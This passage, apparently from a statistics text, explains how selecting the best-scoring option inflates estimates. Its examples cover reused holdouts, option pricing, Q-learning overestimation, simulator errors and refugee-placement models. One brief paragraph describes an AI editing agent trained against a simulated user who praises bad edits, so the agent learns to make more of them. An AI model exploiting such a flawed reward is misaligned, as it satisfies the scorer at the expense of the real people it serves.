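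Another way to audit a search is to run it where there is no real improvement to find. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that trains on its own answers, and put an untrained copy through the same evaluation. On 200 maths problems, answered once before and once after the supposed training, the untrained copy appeared to learn six problems and forget nine. Of 25 competition problems that it had failed in all of its first 128 attempts, it solved seven at least once in the next 128.

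Counting a problem as newly solved only after two successes removed all seven false gains. But across the experiments' 110 comparisons of the untrained model with itself, this stricter rule still counted 5.8% of unsolved problems as newly solved. Pooling all the evaluations of the untrained model into one large baseline and testing each problem against it eliminated the false gains.

A planner can run the same kind of check by replacing every proposed change with a copy of the baseline, each with its own seeds, then running the whole search and recording the final score. Any gain over the baseline's true value is luck, and the average gain over several such searches estimates how much the search inflates the final score when no change has any effect.

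### How a held-out set wears out

Suppose the planner scores every new incumbent on the same 100 held-out seeds and keeps adjusting it until that score rises too. Those seeds then influence the choice just as the search seeds do. The first held-out score is unbiased, but each time the planner acts on a score, the next option is chosen partly for its luck on those seeds.

*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how quickly reusing held-out cases can inflate a score. Its example had 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 measurements and a label chosen by coin flip, so no rule could be expected to predict more than 50% of new labels correctly. The analyst looked for measurements that seemed related to the label in the training cases and kept those that showed the same relationship in the held-out cases. A rule combining 500 of them scored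 over 63% on the held-out cases.

The checks caused the error. A correlation measured on 10,000 cases has a standard error of 0.01. If 500 measurements pass the check, and each leans in the lucky direction by about 1.5 standard errors, their combined vote will be right about 63% of the time on those cases. If the analyst had instead tested 500 complete rules fixed in advance and reported the best, luck would have raised its score by only about 1.5 percentage points, because that score includes the luck of one rule rather than the combined luck of 500 measurements.

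According to *The Generic Holdout*, the number of questions an analyst can answer reliably from a dataset can grow exponentially with the dataset's size if the questions are fixed in advance. If each question depends on earlier answers and the analyst takes no precautions, the number grows only in proportion to the size.

#### Revealing less with each answer

In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), the same group had begun the formal study of questions that depend on earlier answers. Their solution is to let the analyst explore the training data freely but reach the held-out data only through a program that reveals very little. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, give the steps of this program, called Thresholdout:

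1. The analyst submits a quantity to check, such as the accuracy of a rule.
2. The program calculates its average on the training data and on the held-out data.
3. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, with some random noise added, the program returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
4. Otherwise, the program returns the held-out average plus random noise, and uses up one unit of a fixed budget.
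5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The noise ensures that changing any one held-out case would barely affect the probability of any answer. This property is called *differential privacy*, because its original purpose was to protect people whose records are in a database. If the answers hardly depend on any individual case, the analyst can't tailor a rule to chance patterns in those cases. Thresholdout can check a number of quantities that grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number that fail the check grows no faster than the square of that size.

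Simply restricting each answer to yes or no limits the risk of being misled when a search learns from earlier scores. Ten such answers can produce at most 1,024 different histories, so the analyst can end up asking at most 1,024 different final questions. If each question would mislead with a probability of one in a million when asked on its own, the final one misleads with a probability of at most about one in a thousand.

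In the coin-flip experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% accuracy, but its answers could be wrong by up to 0.04, eight times the standard error of an accuracy measured on 10,000 cases. The planner's standard error is 2 points, so a threshold of eight standard errors would be 16 points, far larger than the effects in the running example. Thresholdout is designed for large datasets that nobody can replace, such as medical records. A planner with a simulator can usually draw new seeds instead.

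### SIREN: repeated splits over a frozen shortlist

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a middle course for developers who tune prompts and have a limited supply of test questions. Their method, SIREN, begins when the search has ended. The developer freezes a shortlist of candidates and takes a pool of questions that the search never used, then follows these steps:

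1. Split the pool randomly into two halves.
2. Score every shortlisted candidate on one half, and give each a weight that rises with its score.
3. Score the candidates on the other half and take the weighted average.
4. Repeat with new random splits, ten in their experiments, and average the results.

This resembles cross-validation, except that each split produces a set of weights instead of a single winner. The weights make the confidence interval more reliable. When two candidates are nearly tied, a single question can change which one wins, and the mathematics behind the interval no longer holds. In simulations with a single winner per split, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so as little as 89.8% of the time. With weights, they did so 93.7% to 96.0% of the time.

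The guarantee holds only if the question pool is large and independent of the search, and the shortlist and the number of splits stay fixed. It applies only to the search that was run, so it doesn't predict how a second search would turn out.

SIREN estimates the value of the weighted mixture, which can differ a lot from the value of the top candidate. In the main experiments, a candidate's weight was proportional to e raised to the power of its accuracy, which was between 0 and 1. Two candidates with accuracies of 0.34 and 0.25 would get weights of 52% and 48%, so the mixture is close to a plain average of the shortlist. A developer who will deploy only the top candidate needs a weighting that favors it more strongly, which brings back some of the difficulty with ties.

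In the experiments on maths questions with random search as the tuner, the winner's score on the full pool averaged 3.06 percentage points above the mixture's value, while SIREN's estimate of that value was almost exactly right. Picking the winner on one half of the pool and scoring it on the other half removes the winner's curse, but the resulting estimates were still 2.25 points above the mixture's value. Most of the 3.06 points therefore reflects the difference between the best candidate and the mixture, and well under 1 point is probably due to the winner's curse.

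### Three sets of seeds

With a simulator, the planner can use a simpler procedure that needs no weights or added noise:

1. Before starting, set aside three separate blocks of seeds, for the search, the shortlist and the final estimate. Fix the number of final rollouts.
2. Search on the first block in any way, including reusing its seeds and proposing new options based on the scores.
3. Stop the search and freeze a shortlist of perhaps five options. Run all of them, and the baseline, on the second block, with every option on the same seeds. Choose the winner from these scores alone.
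4. Freeze the winner. Run it and the baseline on the third block, once, and report the difference with its interval.

The second block is needed because the search inflates some scores more than others. This uneven inflation is why fresh seeds reversed the ranking of Metoyer's finalists.

The planner also selects on the second block's scores, so it can't report the highest one as the winner's value. If the five options are equally good and each has 100 rollouts, with scores correlated at 0.75, the highest score is 1.16 points too high on average. No choice depended on the third block, so the earlier proof for fresh seeds applies to it, however the search worked. With 400 rollouts each for the winner and the baseline, and the same correlation, the estimated effect has a standard error of 0.71 points and a 95% interval of about ±1.4 points. The last two stages together take 1,400 rollouts.

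If the planner resumes searching because the final result is disappointing, the third block can be used only as search data, and the next final estimate needs new seeds. The same applies if a language model proposes the options and its input includes a log of the final results.

The planner should also report every final estimate, including those from abandoned searches. If three complete searches produce equally good winners and the planner reports only the highest of the three final estimates, that estimate is about 0.6 points too high on average, even though each search used its final seeds only once.

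## Plans with several decisions in sequence

A health ministry might decide today whether to close schools, then decide what to do next in a month, once it has seen how far the epidemic has spread. The value of closing schools depends partly on that second decision, so the planner has to work backwards, finding the best later action for each situation that could arise and using its value to judge the first action. Each of these values is the highest of several noisy scores, so it tends to be too high. This winner's curse passes into the estimate for the first action.

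Suppose the ministry will choose between two later actions, both worth exactly 50 points in every situation. The planner simulates 100 situations that might follow a closure. In each one, they run 100 rollouts of each action, which gives each action's score a standard error of 2 points. They then record the higher score, which is m(2) × 2 = 1.13 points too high on average. The 100 recorded scores average about 51.13, with a standard error of 0.17. Averaging over many situations removes nearly all the noise but none of the bias, because each recorded score is too high by the same amount on average. With 10,000 situations, the average would still be about 51.13, with a smaller standard error.

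Running 400 rollouts per action in each situation reduces the bias to 0.56 points. Simulating 25 situations instead of 100 then keeps the computing time the same. But if the values of the situations have a standard deviation of 5 points, this variation contributes a standard error of 1 point with 25 situations, compared with 0.5 points with 100.

The bias also accumulates over longer plans. If the ministry faces five later decisions in a row, each between two equally good actions whose estimates have independent errors with a standard error of 2 points, taking the higher estimate each time adds an average of 1.13 points of bias per decision. The first action then looks 5.6 points too good on average.

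First actions usually leave different numbers of choices open, so the planner overestimates them by different amounts and may pick the wrong one. Suppose that keeping schools open commits the ministry to a single later action worth 50.5, so its estimate is unbiased. Closing schools is worth 50 but appears to be worth 51.13, so with 100 situations for each, the planner closes the schools about 99% of the time. Flexibility can have real value if the ministry will learn something that shows which later action is better. Here it learns nothing useful, so the apparent value of flexibility comes entirely from chance.

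### High and low estimates from a simulated tree

Pricing American options is the clearest example, because the holder faces the same simple decision on every date. An American option is a contract that lets its holder buy or sell a share at a fixed price on any date until it expires. It is called "the contract" below, to avoid confusion with the planner's options. On each date the holder compares the payoff from exercising now, which is known, with the average payoff from holding on and acting well later, which usually has to be simulated. Only the second is noisy, so the error is a little smaller than when both are. If the two true values are equal and the simulated average has a standard error of 2, the higher of the two figures is 0.80 too high on average.

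*Enhanced Monte Carlo Estimates for American Option Prices* (Broadie, Glasserman and Jain, 1997) describes a method that Broadie and Glasserman had introduced for contracts with a limited number of exercise dates. The method simulates several possible prices for the next date, then several more from each of those, and so on until expiry. It then works back through this tree and calculates two estimates of the option's value at every node.

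The high estimate is the larger of the payoff from exercising now and the average over all the branches. The low estimate separates choosing from valuing:

1. Set one branch aside.
2. Average the other branches. If that average is below the payoff from exercising now, record the payoff. Otherwise, record the value of the branch set aside.
3. Repeat with each branch set aside in turn, and average the recorded numbers.

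This is leave-one-out cross-validation at every node of the tree.

In one of their examples, the holder can pay $100 for a share that now costs $105.67, so exercising pays $5.67. Three simulated futures pay $12.66, $0 and $8.41 half a year later. After a 2.5% discount for the delay, they average $6.85, which is the high estimate. For the low estimate, the program sets aside each future in turn and exercises if the other two have a discounted average below $5.67. Otherwise it holds and records the discounted payoff of the future it set aside. With the $12.66 set aside, the other two average $4.10, so it exercises and records $5.67. With the $0 set aside, the other two average well over $5.67, so it holds and records $0. With the $8.41 set aside, it also holds and records $8.20. The low estimate is the average of these three amounts, $4.62.

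Both estimates at this node are below the true value, which is $7.20 according to a formula. "High" and "low" describe averages over many trees, so either estimate from a single tree can be above or below the true value. The complete tree in the example gives estimates of $3.43 and $4.16 for the contract's price today. Broadie and colleagues average each estimate over many trees, then use a cautious interval that runs from the lower confidence limit of the low estimate to the upper confidence limit of the high one.

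More trees reduce the noise but not the bias. Reducing the bias takes more branches per node, which greatly increases the computation. With 50 branches per node, a tree has 125,000 endpoints for four dates including today, and nearly 10¹⁷ for eleven. Broadie and colleagues save work by not branching where the decision is already clear, or where a formula gives the value of holding on. This also removes the bias at those nodes, because there is no longer a noisy average to compare.

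#### An unbiased estimate, at a price

Broadie and Glasserman argued that problems of this kind have no unbiased estimator in general. *Unbiased Optimal Stopping via the MUSE* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gets around this by using a random number of simulated futures. The method starts with a crude estimate from one future. The first correction is the average change from using two futures instead of one, the next is the average change from using four instead of two, and so on. The crude estimate plus all the corrections equals the true value. Because this sum has infinitely many terms, the program draws one term at random and divides it by the probability of drawing it. On average, the result equals the full sum.

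The method works only if near ties between exercising and holding are rare. The estimate then has finite variance, and the number of simulated futures has a finite average but infinite variance, so the method doesn't contradict the limit described earlier for functions with corners. For a contract on five shares with four exercise dates, the program estimated a price of 2.161 with a standard error of 0.004, within an established method's interval of 2.154 to 2.164. The amount of computation still grows exponentially with the number of dates, and Zhou and colleagues call the method prohibitively slow for long horizons.

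### When the same paths set the rule and the price

The most popular method, by Longstaff and Schwartz, avoids branching altogether:

1. Simulate many complete price paths up to expiry.
2. On the last date before expiry, fit a curve that predicts each path's later payoff from its current price.
3. On each path, exercise if the payoff now is above the curve. Otherwise, keep that path's own later payoff.
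4. Move back one date and repeat. The price is the average payoff over all paths.

The curve is a weighted sum of several functions of the current prices, called *regressors*, such as the price and its square.

Each path helps to fit the curve used to make decisions on that same path. If a path's price is about to rise sharply, its large later payoff raises the curve, which makes the program more likely to hold when holding is profitable. A real holder could not know that the rise was coming. Analysts call the resulting overestimate *look-ahead bias*.

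A test problem from Zhou and colleagues shows how much perfect foresight would raise the average result. A player sees up to seven random numbers one at a time, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and may stop at any of them and keep that number. The best rule averages 1.09. A program that looks at all seven and takes the highest averages 1.35, which no player could achieve without seeing the later numbers in advance. Look-ahead bias in a fitted curve also comes from using future information, but the effect is much weaker.

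A curve with few regressors can't describe the best exercise rule exactly, so the fitted rule earns less than the best one would, which biases the price downward. The Longstaff–Schwartz price contains both this error and look-ahead bias, so it can be too high or too low. The standard way to remove look-ahead bias is to fit the rule on one set of paths and value it on a second, independent set. This leaves only the downward error but doubles the amount of simulation.

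#### Leaving out one path at a time

Woo, Liu and Choi (2018), in *Leave-One-Out Least Square Monte Carlo Algorithm for Pricing American Options*, remove the bias without a second set. For each path, they use the curve that the other paths would have produced. They don't need to refit it thousands of times, because a standard formula gives the answer from the original fit:

corrected prediction = prediction − error × h / (1 − h)

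Here the error is the path's later payoff minus the payoff predicted for it, and h is the path's *leverage*, the amount its prediction rises when its payoff rises by 1.

The paper's example has three paths. On the second, holding turns out to pay 4 more than exercising. The line fitted through all three points predicts a gain of 1 from holding, so the program holds and collects the 4. The path's leverage is 5/14 (the paper prints 5/13, but the three leverages must add up to 2). The corrected prediction, which leaves out the path's own payoff, is 1 − 3 × 5/9 = −0.67, so the program exercises instead.

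The leverages of N paths add up to the number of regressors M, so the average leverage is M/N. Woo and colleagues prove that the look-ahead bias shrinks at least in proportion to M/N, apart from an arbitrarily small amount. In their experiments, the bias rose almost linearly with M/N when M/N was small.

The bias was negligible for a contract on one share, as Longstaff and Schwartz had found. For a contract on the average of four shares, with a true price of 28.007, the test used 16 regressors and 40,000 paths. The ordinary method overestimated the price by 0.235. Using two independent sets of paths underestimated it by 0.117, and leaving out one path at a time underestimated it by 0.109.

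They also priced an interest-rate swap that a bank can cancel once a year for 20 years, using 10,000 paths and increasingly rich sets of regressors.

| Regressors | Ordinary method | Two sets of paths | Leave one out | Look-ahead bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 9.09 | 9.04 | 9.06 | 0.04 |
| 28 | 9.45 | 9.38 | 9.38 | 0.07 |
| 32 | 9.48 | 9.39 | 9.39 | 0.09 |
| 66 | 9.53 | 9.40 | 9.36 | 0.18 |

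All three prices rose when the number of regressors went from 11 to 28, so the exercise rule improved. After that, the ordinary price kept rising while the other two stayed flat, so the later gains were mostly look-ahead bias. An analyst who judged regressors by the ordinary price would keep adding them. A bank that bought the contract at the inflated price would overpay, because no exercise rule can earn the extra amount.

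The ordinary method took 65.54 seconds, leaving out one path at a time took 65.60, and using two sets of paths took 131.02. When one path is left out, it can still influence its own decision indirectly, through the later decisions on other paths. With thousands of paths this effect should be tiny, and the close agreement between the last two methods' estimates supports that.

### Learning the values from experience

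A program can also learn a plan by acting and observing the results, without working backwards through a tree. *Q-learning* is a standard way to do this. The program, called an agent, keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each state. After taking an action, it receives a reward, arrives in a new state and moves the action's value part of the way towards

reward + γ × highest estimated value in the new state

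where γ (gamma), a number slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. The highest estimate carries a winner's curse, and the update copies it into the value of the earlier action. That value then feeds into the actions before it. In a loop where the agent keeps returning to similar states, a constant excess of 1.13 points per step builds up to γ / (1 − γ) times as much, which is 21 points when γ is 0.95.

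*Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) analyses positive and negative errors separately and finds that taking the maximum can amplify the positive ones. The asymmetry is between the upper bounds on the two errors, so it may not appear in every run.

van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning*, demonstrated the problem with roulette. The agent could place any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all of which lose about 5 cents on average, or walk away with nothing. With γ at 0.95 and after 100,000 trials of every action, Q-learning valued all the bets at between $22.63 and $22.67, so the agent would never leave the table. The agent in this version gave equal weight to all its past updates, so early overestimates were slow to fade. Once the noise has gone, halving the remaining error takes about a million times as many trials. A version that gave more weight to recent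 updates still valued the bets at about $9.60.

#### One table to choose, another to value

Van Hasselt's remedy, *double Q-learning*, keeps two tables, A and B, and updates one of them, picked at random, after each step. To update A, the agent finds the action with the highest value in A but uses that action's value from B. To update B, it does the reverse. Each experience goes into only one table, so the luck that makes an action look best in A doesn't raise its value in B. In the roulette game, double Q-learning approached the right values much faster than Q-learning.

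Double Q-learning can undervalue actions, for the same reason that cross-validation underestimates the best option: table A sometimes picks an inferior action.

Better choices also don't guarantee accurate values. In a small grid where an agent had to reach a goal, double Q-learning earned far more per step than Q-learning. But after 10,000 steps, its estimate for the starting position was not much closer than Q-learning's to the true value of 0.36.

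In a textbook example by Sutton and Barto, the first choice is between going right, which ends the game with a reward of 0, and going left, which leads to a state with many actions whose rewards average −0.1 but vary widely. Going left is worse on average, but it looks better because the highest of many noisy estimates is probably above zero. *Analysis of approximate linear programming solution to Markov decision problem* (2025) repeated the test with agents that acted at random 10% of the time and so went left at least 5% of the time. Q-learning overestimated substantially, and even double Q-learning went left slightly more than 5% of the time.

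#### Errors without any randomness

van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, studied DQN, a version of Q-learning in which a neural network estimates the values. They tested it on 49 Atari video games that had no randomness of their own. DQN overestimated in all 49, because the network's estimates were imperfect and the maximum favours any error that happens to be positive. If two equally good actions have errors of +2 and −2, the higher estimate is 2 points too high whether the errors come from luck or from a poor fit. More rollouts of a noisy simulator would not remove an error of the second kind.

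An overestimate that is the same everywhere leaves the ranking of actions unchanged, and DQN played the game Pong perfectly despite such an overestimate. Uneven overestimates did harm in the games Asterix and Wizard of Wor, where scores dropped when the value estimates began to climb. DQN already kept an older copy of its network to stabilise learning, so van Hasselt and colleagues let the current network choose the action and used the older copy to estimate its value. This small change, called Double DQN, raised the median score from 93.5% to 114.7%, on a scale where 0% is the score from random play and 100% is a human tester's score.

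But the older copy shares many of the current network's errors. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found that Double DQN still overestimated in 56 of 57 games. Training two value functions, each using the other to value its choices, reduced the overestimation in 42 games and improved performance in 47.

Separating the two functions further did not always help. With completely separate networks, they often undervalued actions, and the overall gain over Double DQN was 23% instead of 31%. Also training the networks on separate data lowered the estimates further and made the agents play much worse. Each function then had less experience to learn from, much as splitting the planner's rollouts in half leads to a worse choice.

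### What later estimators change

Most later methods adjust the estimate so it falls between the two extremes. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) describes several of them. Averaged Q-learning averages several estimates of each action's value before taking the maximum, which reduces the noise. Maxmin Q-learning takes the lowest of several estimates for each action, then the highest of those across actions. Others replace the maximum with a weighted average that favours higher values.

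In *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022), Waltz and Okhrin propose the T-Estimator, which averages the scores of all actions that do not score significantly below the highest. The user controls the bias through the significance level. At 50%, the estimator uses only the highest score, as in ordinary Q-learning. Lower levels include more actions, which lowers the estimate.

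The table shows the average errors, in points, of four of these rules applied to the ministry's two later actions, with 100 rollouts per action. Errors are relative to the value of the better action. The second and third rules split each action's rollouts in half.

| Rule | Both actions worth 50 | Actions worth 50 and 52 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | +1.13 | +0.40 |
| One half chooses, the other values | 0 | −0.62 |
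| Maxmin with two halves | −0.28 | −1.04 |
| T-Estimator at the 5% level | +0.29 | −0.44 |

No rule is best in both columns, and a planner who needs to simulate doesn't know which column applies. Waltz and Okhrin point out that Maxmin is hard to fine-tune because the number of estimates must be a whole number. In the first column, the error is +1.13 with one estimate and −0.28 with two, and no setting gives a value in between. They also cite evidence that an error in either direction can be harmless, depending on the problem, and offer a version that adjusts the significance level by comparing its estimates with the rewards it receives.

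The planner needs none of these rules to value a finished plan. They can freeze the plan, including its rule for each later decision, and run it from the start on unused seeds, as with a single option. The plan's decisions then can't use information about later random outcomes.

This fails if the plan makes its later decisions by running further rollouts inside the simulation, and those rollouts continue the main run's sequence of random numbers. One of them will then simulate exactly the future the main run is about to have, so the plan's choice will depend on random outcomes that haven't happened yet. The rollouts used for deciding therefore need their own seeds, separate from the main run's.

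## Simulator errors that fresh seeds cannot reveal

Fresh seeds remove the winner's curse from an option's score, but the score still estimates the option's value in the simulator, which can be very different from its real value.

An option's score therefore contains two kinds of error:

score = real value + fixed error + luck

The *fixed error* is the option's simulated value minus its real value. Unlike luck, it is the same in every rollout, so nothing in the rollouts shows how large it is.

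### Unlimited rollouts of a flawed simulator

Take the ten options again, and suppose their real values have a standard deviation of 2 points around the baseline's 50. The planner can run unlimited rollouts, so luck no longer affects the estimates, but the simulator has a fixed error for each option. These errors average zero, have a standard deviation of 2 points and are unrelated to each other. For simplicity, the simulator is right about the baseline.

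The arithmetic is the same as for luck with a standard error of 2 points. The winner's simulated effect averages 4.35 points, but half of that is fixed error, so its real effect averages only 2.18. Fresh seeds will give an average of 4.35 again. An option is more likely to win if the simulator overrates it, so selection favours simulator errors just as it favours luck.

Most planners have both problems. The table shows results with luck added back in, at a standard deviation of 20 points per rollout. Averages are in points above the baseline.

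| Rollouts per option | Winner's score | Its score on fresh seeds | Its real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.33 | 3.55 | 1.78 |
| 400 | 4.62 | 4.10 | 2.05 |
| 1,600 | 4.42 | 4.29 | 2.14 |
| Unlimited | 4.35 | 4.35 | 2.18 |

With 100 rollouts per option, fresh seeds remove 1.78 points of overestimate due to luck but leave another 1.78 due to the simulator's fixed errors. More rollouts improve the choice but make the fresh score overstate the real effect by more, because the fixed errors then have more influence on which option wins. With a perfect simulator and unlimited rollouts, the planner would find an option worth 3.08.

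*SIRIS* (2026), a study of simulators in computer systems research, cites earlier work showing that a simulator error cancels out of a comparison if it is the same for every option, but unequal errors can widen, narrow or reverse the difference between options. One simulator it lists, ASTRA-sim 2.0, uses a simplified network model that leaves out congestion. This probably matters little when comparing two designs that send the same traffic, but it would favour a design that sends much more than the other.

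Many fixed errors come from the simulator's inputs. The review *Modelling multiple disease risk factors for microsimulation studies* (2026) describes a model of a health-check programme. When a simulated patient starts taking statins, the model lowers their cholesterol by an amount estimated from clinical trials. Rollouts can show the effects of that reduction but not whether its size is right, because if the trials overstated it, every rollout does too.

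Fixed errors can be very large where a simulator has little relevant data. *A Patient World Model for Early Forecasting of Digital Health Campaign Outcomes* (2026) describes a model trained on records of a health campaign. In one test, the model predicted that about 31% of people would reach the campaign's intended outcome. Quadrupling their exposure to the campaign barely changed this prediction, but removing all exposure raised it to 89%. A planner using the model to compare levels of exposure would have cancelled the campaign, and rerunning the simulation with fresh seeds would have supported the same choice. The study attributes the jump to the training records, in which a person's outcome affects how long they are observed.

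Searches that learn from earlier scores can move steadily towards such errors. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that learns to edit documents by training with a simulated user. If the simulated user praises bad edits that a real person would reject, the agent learns to make more of them. The paper's upper bound on the resulting gap between simulated and real performance grows with the square of the conversation's length.

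### Gains of 60% where no gain was possible

Resettlement agencies decide which city each arriving refugee will live in. In 2018 a team led by Kirk Bansak proposed training a model on past placements to predict each refugee's chance of finding work in each city, then choosing the placements with the highest predicted employment. The team estimated the benefit using the same model's predictions. This study and a later one reported employment gains of 22% to 75%.

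Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, tested this method in an artificial world where no placement policy could raise expected employment. They created refugees with realistic ages, nationalities and education, and 43 cities of realistic sizes. Each refugee's chance of finding work was the average of two numbers, one for the refugee and one for the city. Swapping two refugees between cities therefore leaves their combined chances unchanged, so every way of filling the cities gives the same expected employment.

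Bastani and colleagues trained models on 33,000 refugees placed at random, used the models to place 1,000 new refugees, and repeated the exercise 250 times. With boosted trees, the kind of model used in the 2018 study, the predicted gain was around 60%. A penalised logistic regression and a type of random forest gave smaller false gains. Bastani and colleagues warn against ranking the three, because the order changed when they altered the artificial world.

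They also evaluated the placements with models retrained on random resamples of the data, as the later study had done. This reduced the false gain for boosted trees but left it large, and it didn't help the logistic regression at all. It removed most of the error for the forests, but not in some other versions of the world.

To see how common the method is, Bastani and colleagues searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* for papers that estimate a model from data, use it to optimise a decision and report the improvement. They found 55, of which 53 measured the improvement with a model, and 35 of those used the same model that had chosen the decision. The most common defences of the method were the model's accuracy (25 papers) and the stability of the results (19). Only nine papers gave confidence intervals, and none of the intervals accounted for the optimisation. A language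 model screened the abstracts, so the search may have missed some papers, but the pattern is too strong for that to matter much.

### Why the usual safeguards failed

Bastani and colleagues construct an example in which none of a policy's estimated benefit is real, even though past decisions were random and the model evaluating the policy predicts well on new data and was trained on separate data from the model that chose it. Researchers often trust estimates that meet these conditions.

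Suppose a drug's benefit rises steadily with the dose, from 0 points at no dose to 100 points at 99% of the maximum dose, then falls to zero at the maximum. Researchers give patients random doses and fit a straight line to the results. The line explains 96% of the variation in benefit, because only 1% of patients received doses in the range where the benefit collapses. But the line keeps rising up to the maximum dose, so it predicts the greatest benefit there, 99.5 points, when the real benefit is zero. With plenty of data, a second trial would produce the same line, so choosing the dose with one line and evaluating it with the other doesn't correct the error.

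A more flexible model could capture the collapse, but it would need *regularisation*, a penalty or restriction that stops it from fitting noise, and regularisation can also cause fixed errors. In the paper's second example, refugees go to one of two cities, and nearly all past refugees went to city B. A refugee's outcome depends on a personal trait, such as education, not on the city. Suppose each unit of the trait adds 10 points to the outcome.

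The data show clearly that the trait matters in city B, but contain too few people to show whether it matters equally in city A. Because of the penalty, the model predicts that a unit of the trait is worth 10 points in B but only 5 in A, halfway between no effect and an equal one. Someone one unit below average would actually lose 10 points in either city, but the model predicts a loss of only 5 in A, so the policy sends them there for an apparent gain of 5. Averaged over everyone, the false gain is about 2 points. The model is highly accurate on past placements, and another sample of refugees would give nearly the same predictions. Unlike the first error, this one disappears with enough data, because the model can represent the truth.

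In *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, Kim and Jang (2026) estimated models of how a simulated patient's condition changes after each treatment, then used them to predict the outcome and cost of several treatment strategies. A simple rule picked the strategy with the best predicted outcome among those whose predicted average cost was within the budget. This rule tends to pick strategies whose costs the models underestimate.

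In a simulation of sepsis with 720 patient states, the model could be estimated by counting how often each state followed another. With 1,000 patient histories, the rule chose a strategy that was actually over budget 18.6% of the time. This fell to 2.9% with 5,000 histories and to zero with 20,000. Those errors were mostly due to chance variation in the data.

A simulation of tumour growth required fitted approximate models. One underestimated costs by 14% and another overestimated them by 9%, and neither error shrank with more data. The worst case was a regression model in a test based on intensive-care records. It underestimated costs by only 5% on average, but its errors for individual strategies ranged from 28% too low to 79% too high. With this model, more than 93% of the rule's recommendations went over budget. A stricter rule, which allowed at most a 20% estimated chance of overspending,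 still went over budget in at least 11.7% of its recommendations.

### When a model seems to be the only choice

The best alternative is *inverse probability weighting*, which uses only refugees who happened to be sent to the city the new policy would have picked. It weights each one by 1 divided by the probability of that placement, so that they also represent similar refugees who went elsewhere. The estimate uses only real outcomes, so the model's errors can't inflate it, as long as researchers know the probabilities and test the policy on data that wasn't used to choose it.

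This is often impractical. If all 43 cities were equally likely, only about 23 of 1,000 refugees would have gone to the city the policy picks, so the estimate would be very noisy. If past decisions weren't random, the probabilities may be unknown. A correct model also gives a more accurate estimate than weighting does. In a simulated example in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the typical error was 0.056 for a correct model and 0.099 for weighting. With a wrong model, the error stopped shrinking as the data grew, while weighting's error continued to fall.

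Bastani and colleagues reply that the danger is greatest with a medium amount of data. Data on about 30,000 refugees is enough to train a model that passes the usual checks, but not enough for a precise estimate by weighting. The model's precise but biased figure looks more convincing than the noisy, unbiased one. They advise against evaluating policies with models, even models that look good, and suggest searching for policies whose gains real data can confirm, for example by maximising the chance of a statistically significant gain or by considering only simple policies.

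That is good advice for anyone with randomised data, but it offers little to a planner who has none. They can at least describe the estimate accurately. *From Plausible to Causal* (Goyal and Chandrasekharan, 2026) recommends treating effects measured in simulated online communities as "simulator-conditional", with their relevance to real policy depending on how faithful the simulator is.

The refugee study itself may have been right. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) re-evaluated the 2018 placements on the real data in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*. Past placements in that data were close to random. The actual employment rate was 33.7%, and the table gives the estimated gains in percentage points.

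| Method | Estimated gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 13.2 | none reported |
| Weighting alone | 14.2 | −0.4 to 28.8 |
| Weighting combined with the model | 9.6 | −4.5 to 23.6 |

The model's figure is in line with the others, so the reported gain was probably not due only to selection. Bansak and colleagues suggest that their models pulled predictions towards the average, which would make the differences between cities look too small. But the intervals are wide enough that the real gain could be less than half the model's figure. In a second dataset, weighting alone gave 4.3 points, compared with 8.4 from the model. Bastani and colleagues argue that the method reports a large gain whether or not there is one, but they don't say that the real placements failed.

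### Does the simulator use the option at all?

A simulator can predict outcomes well without representing the options well. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (Koyun, 2026) tested this with the results of 7,207 real clinical trials. Each simulator predicted the difference between the treated group and the comparison group. Koyun also made a second version of each simulator that had the same information about the disease, the patients and the trial's design but none about the drug. If the full version predicts no better, its accuracy doesn't come from information about the drug.

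The table shows how much of the prediction error each version removed, compared with always predicting the average effect. The last column is the share of the drug-blind version's error that disappeared when Koyun added the drug.

| Simulator | Drug hidden | Drug shown | Improvement from the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees trained on past trials | 30% | 21% | −0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46% | 57% | 0.20 |
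| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% | 35% | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36% | 40% | 0.08 |

The boosted trees predicted better than the average, but they did worse when given the drug's identity, so anyone using them to choose between drugs would be ranking noise. Of the three language models, only Claude Sonnet 5 clearly benefited from the drug's identity. Its prediction changed sign 86% of the time when Koyun swapped the two groups in its instructions.

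These improvements may be too low, because the rest of a trial's description often reveals the type of drug. They may also be too high, because the language models could have seen some of the results in training. On 217 comparisons from trials completed after Llama's training data ended, Llama's improvement was 0.01, but the interval ran from −0.10 to 0.12, which is too wide to tell whether seeing results in training inflated the improvements.

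### Scoring the winner in another simulator

If the planner scores the winner in a second simulator, the first simulator's error for that option may not recur. In the running example with unlimited rollouts, suppose the second simulator also has fixed errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, unrelated to the first simulator's errors. The winner's new score then averages 2.18 points above the baseline, which matches its true average advantage. But a single score is still typically off by 2 points, and more rollouts don't reduce that error.

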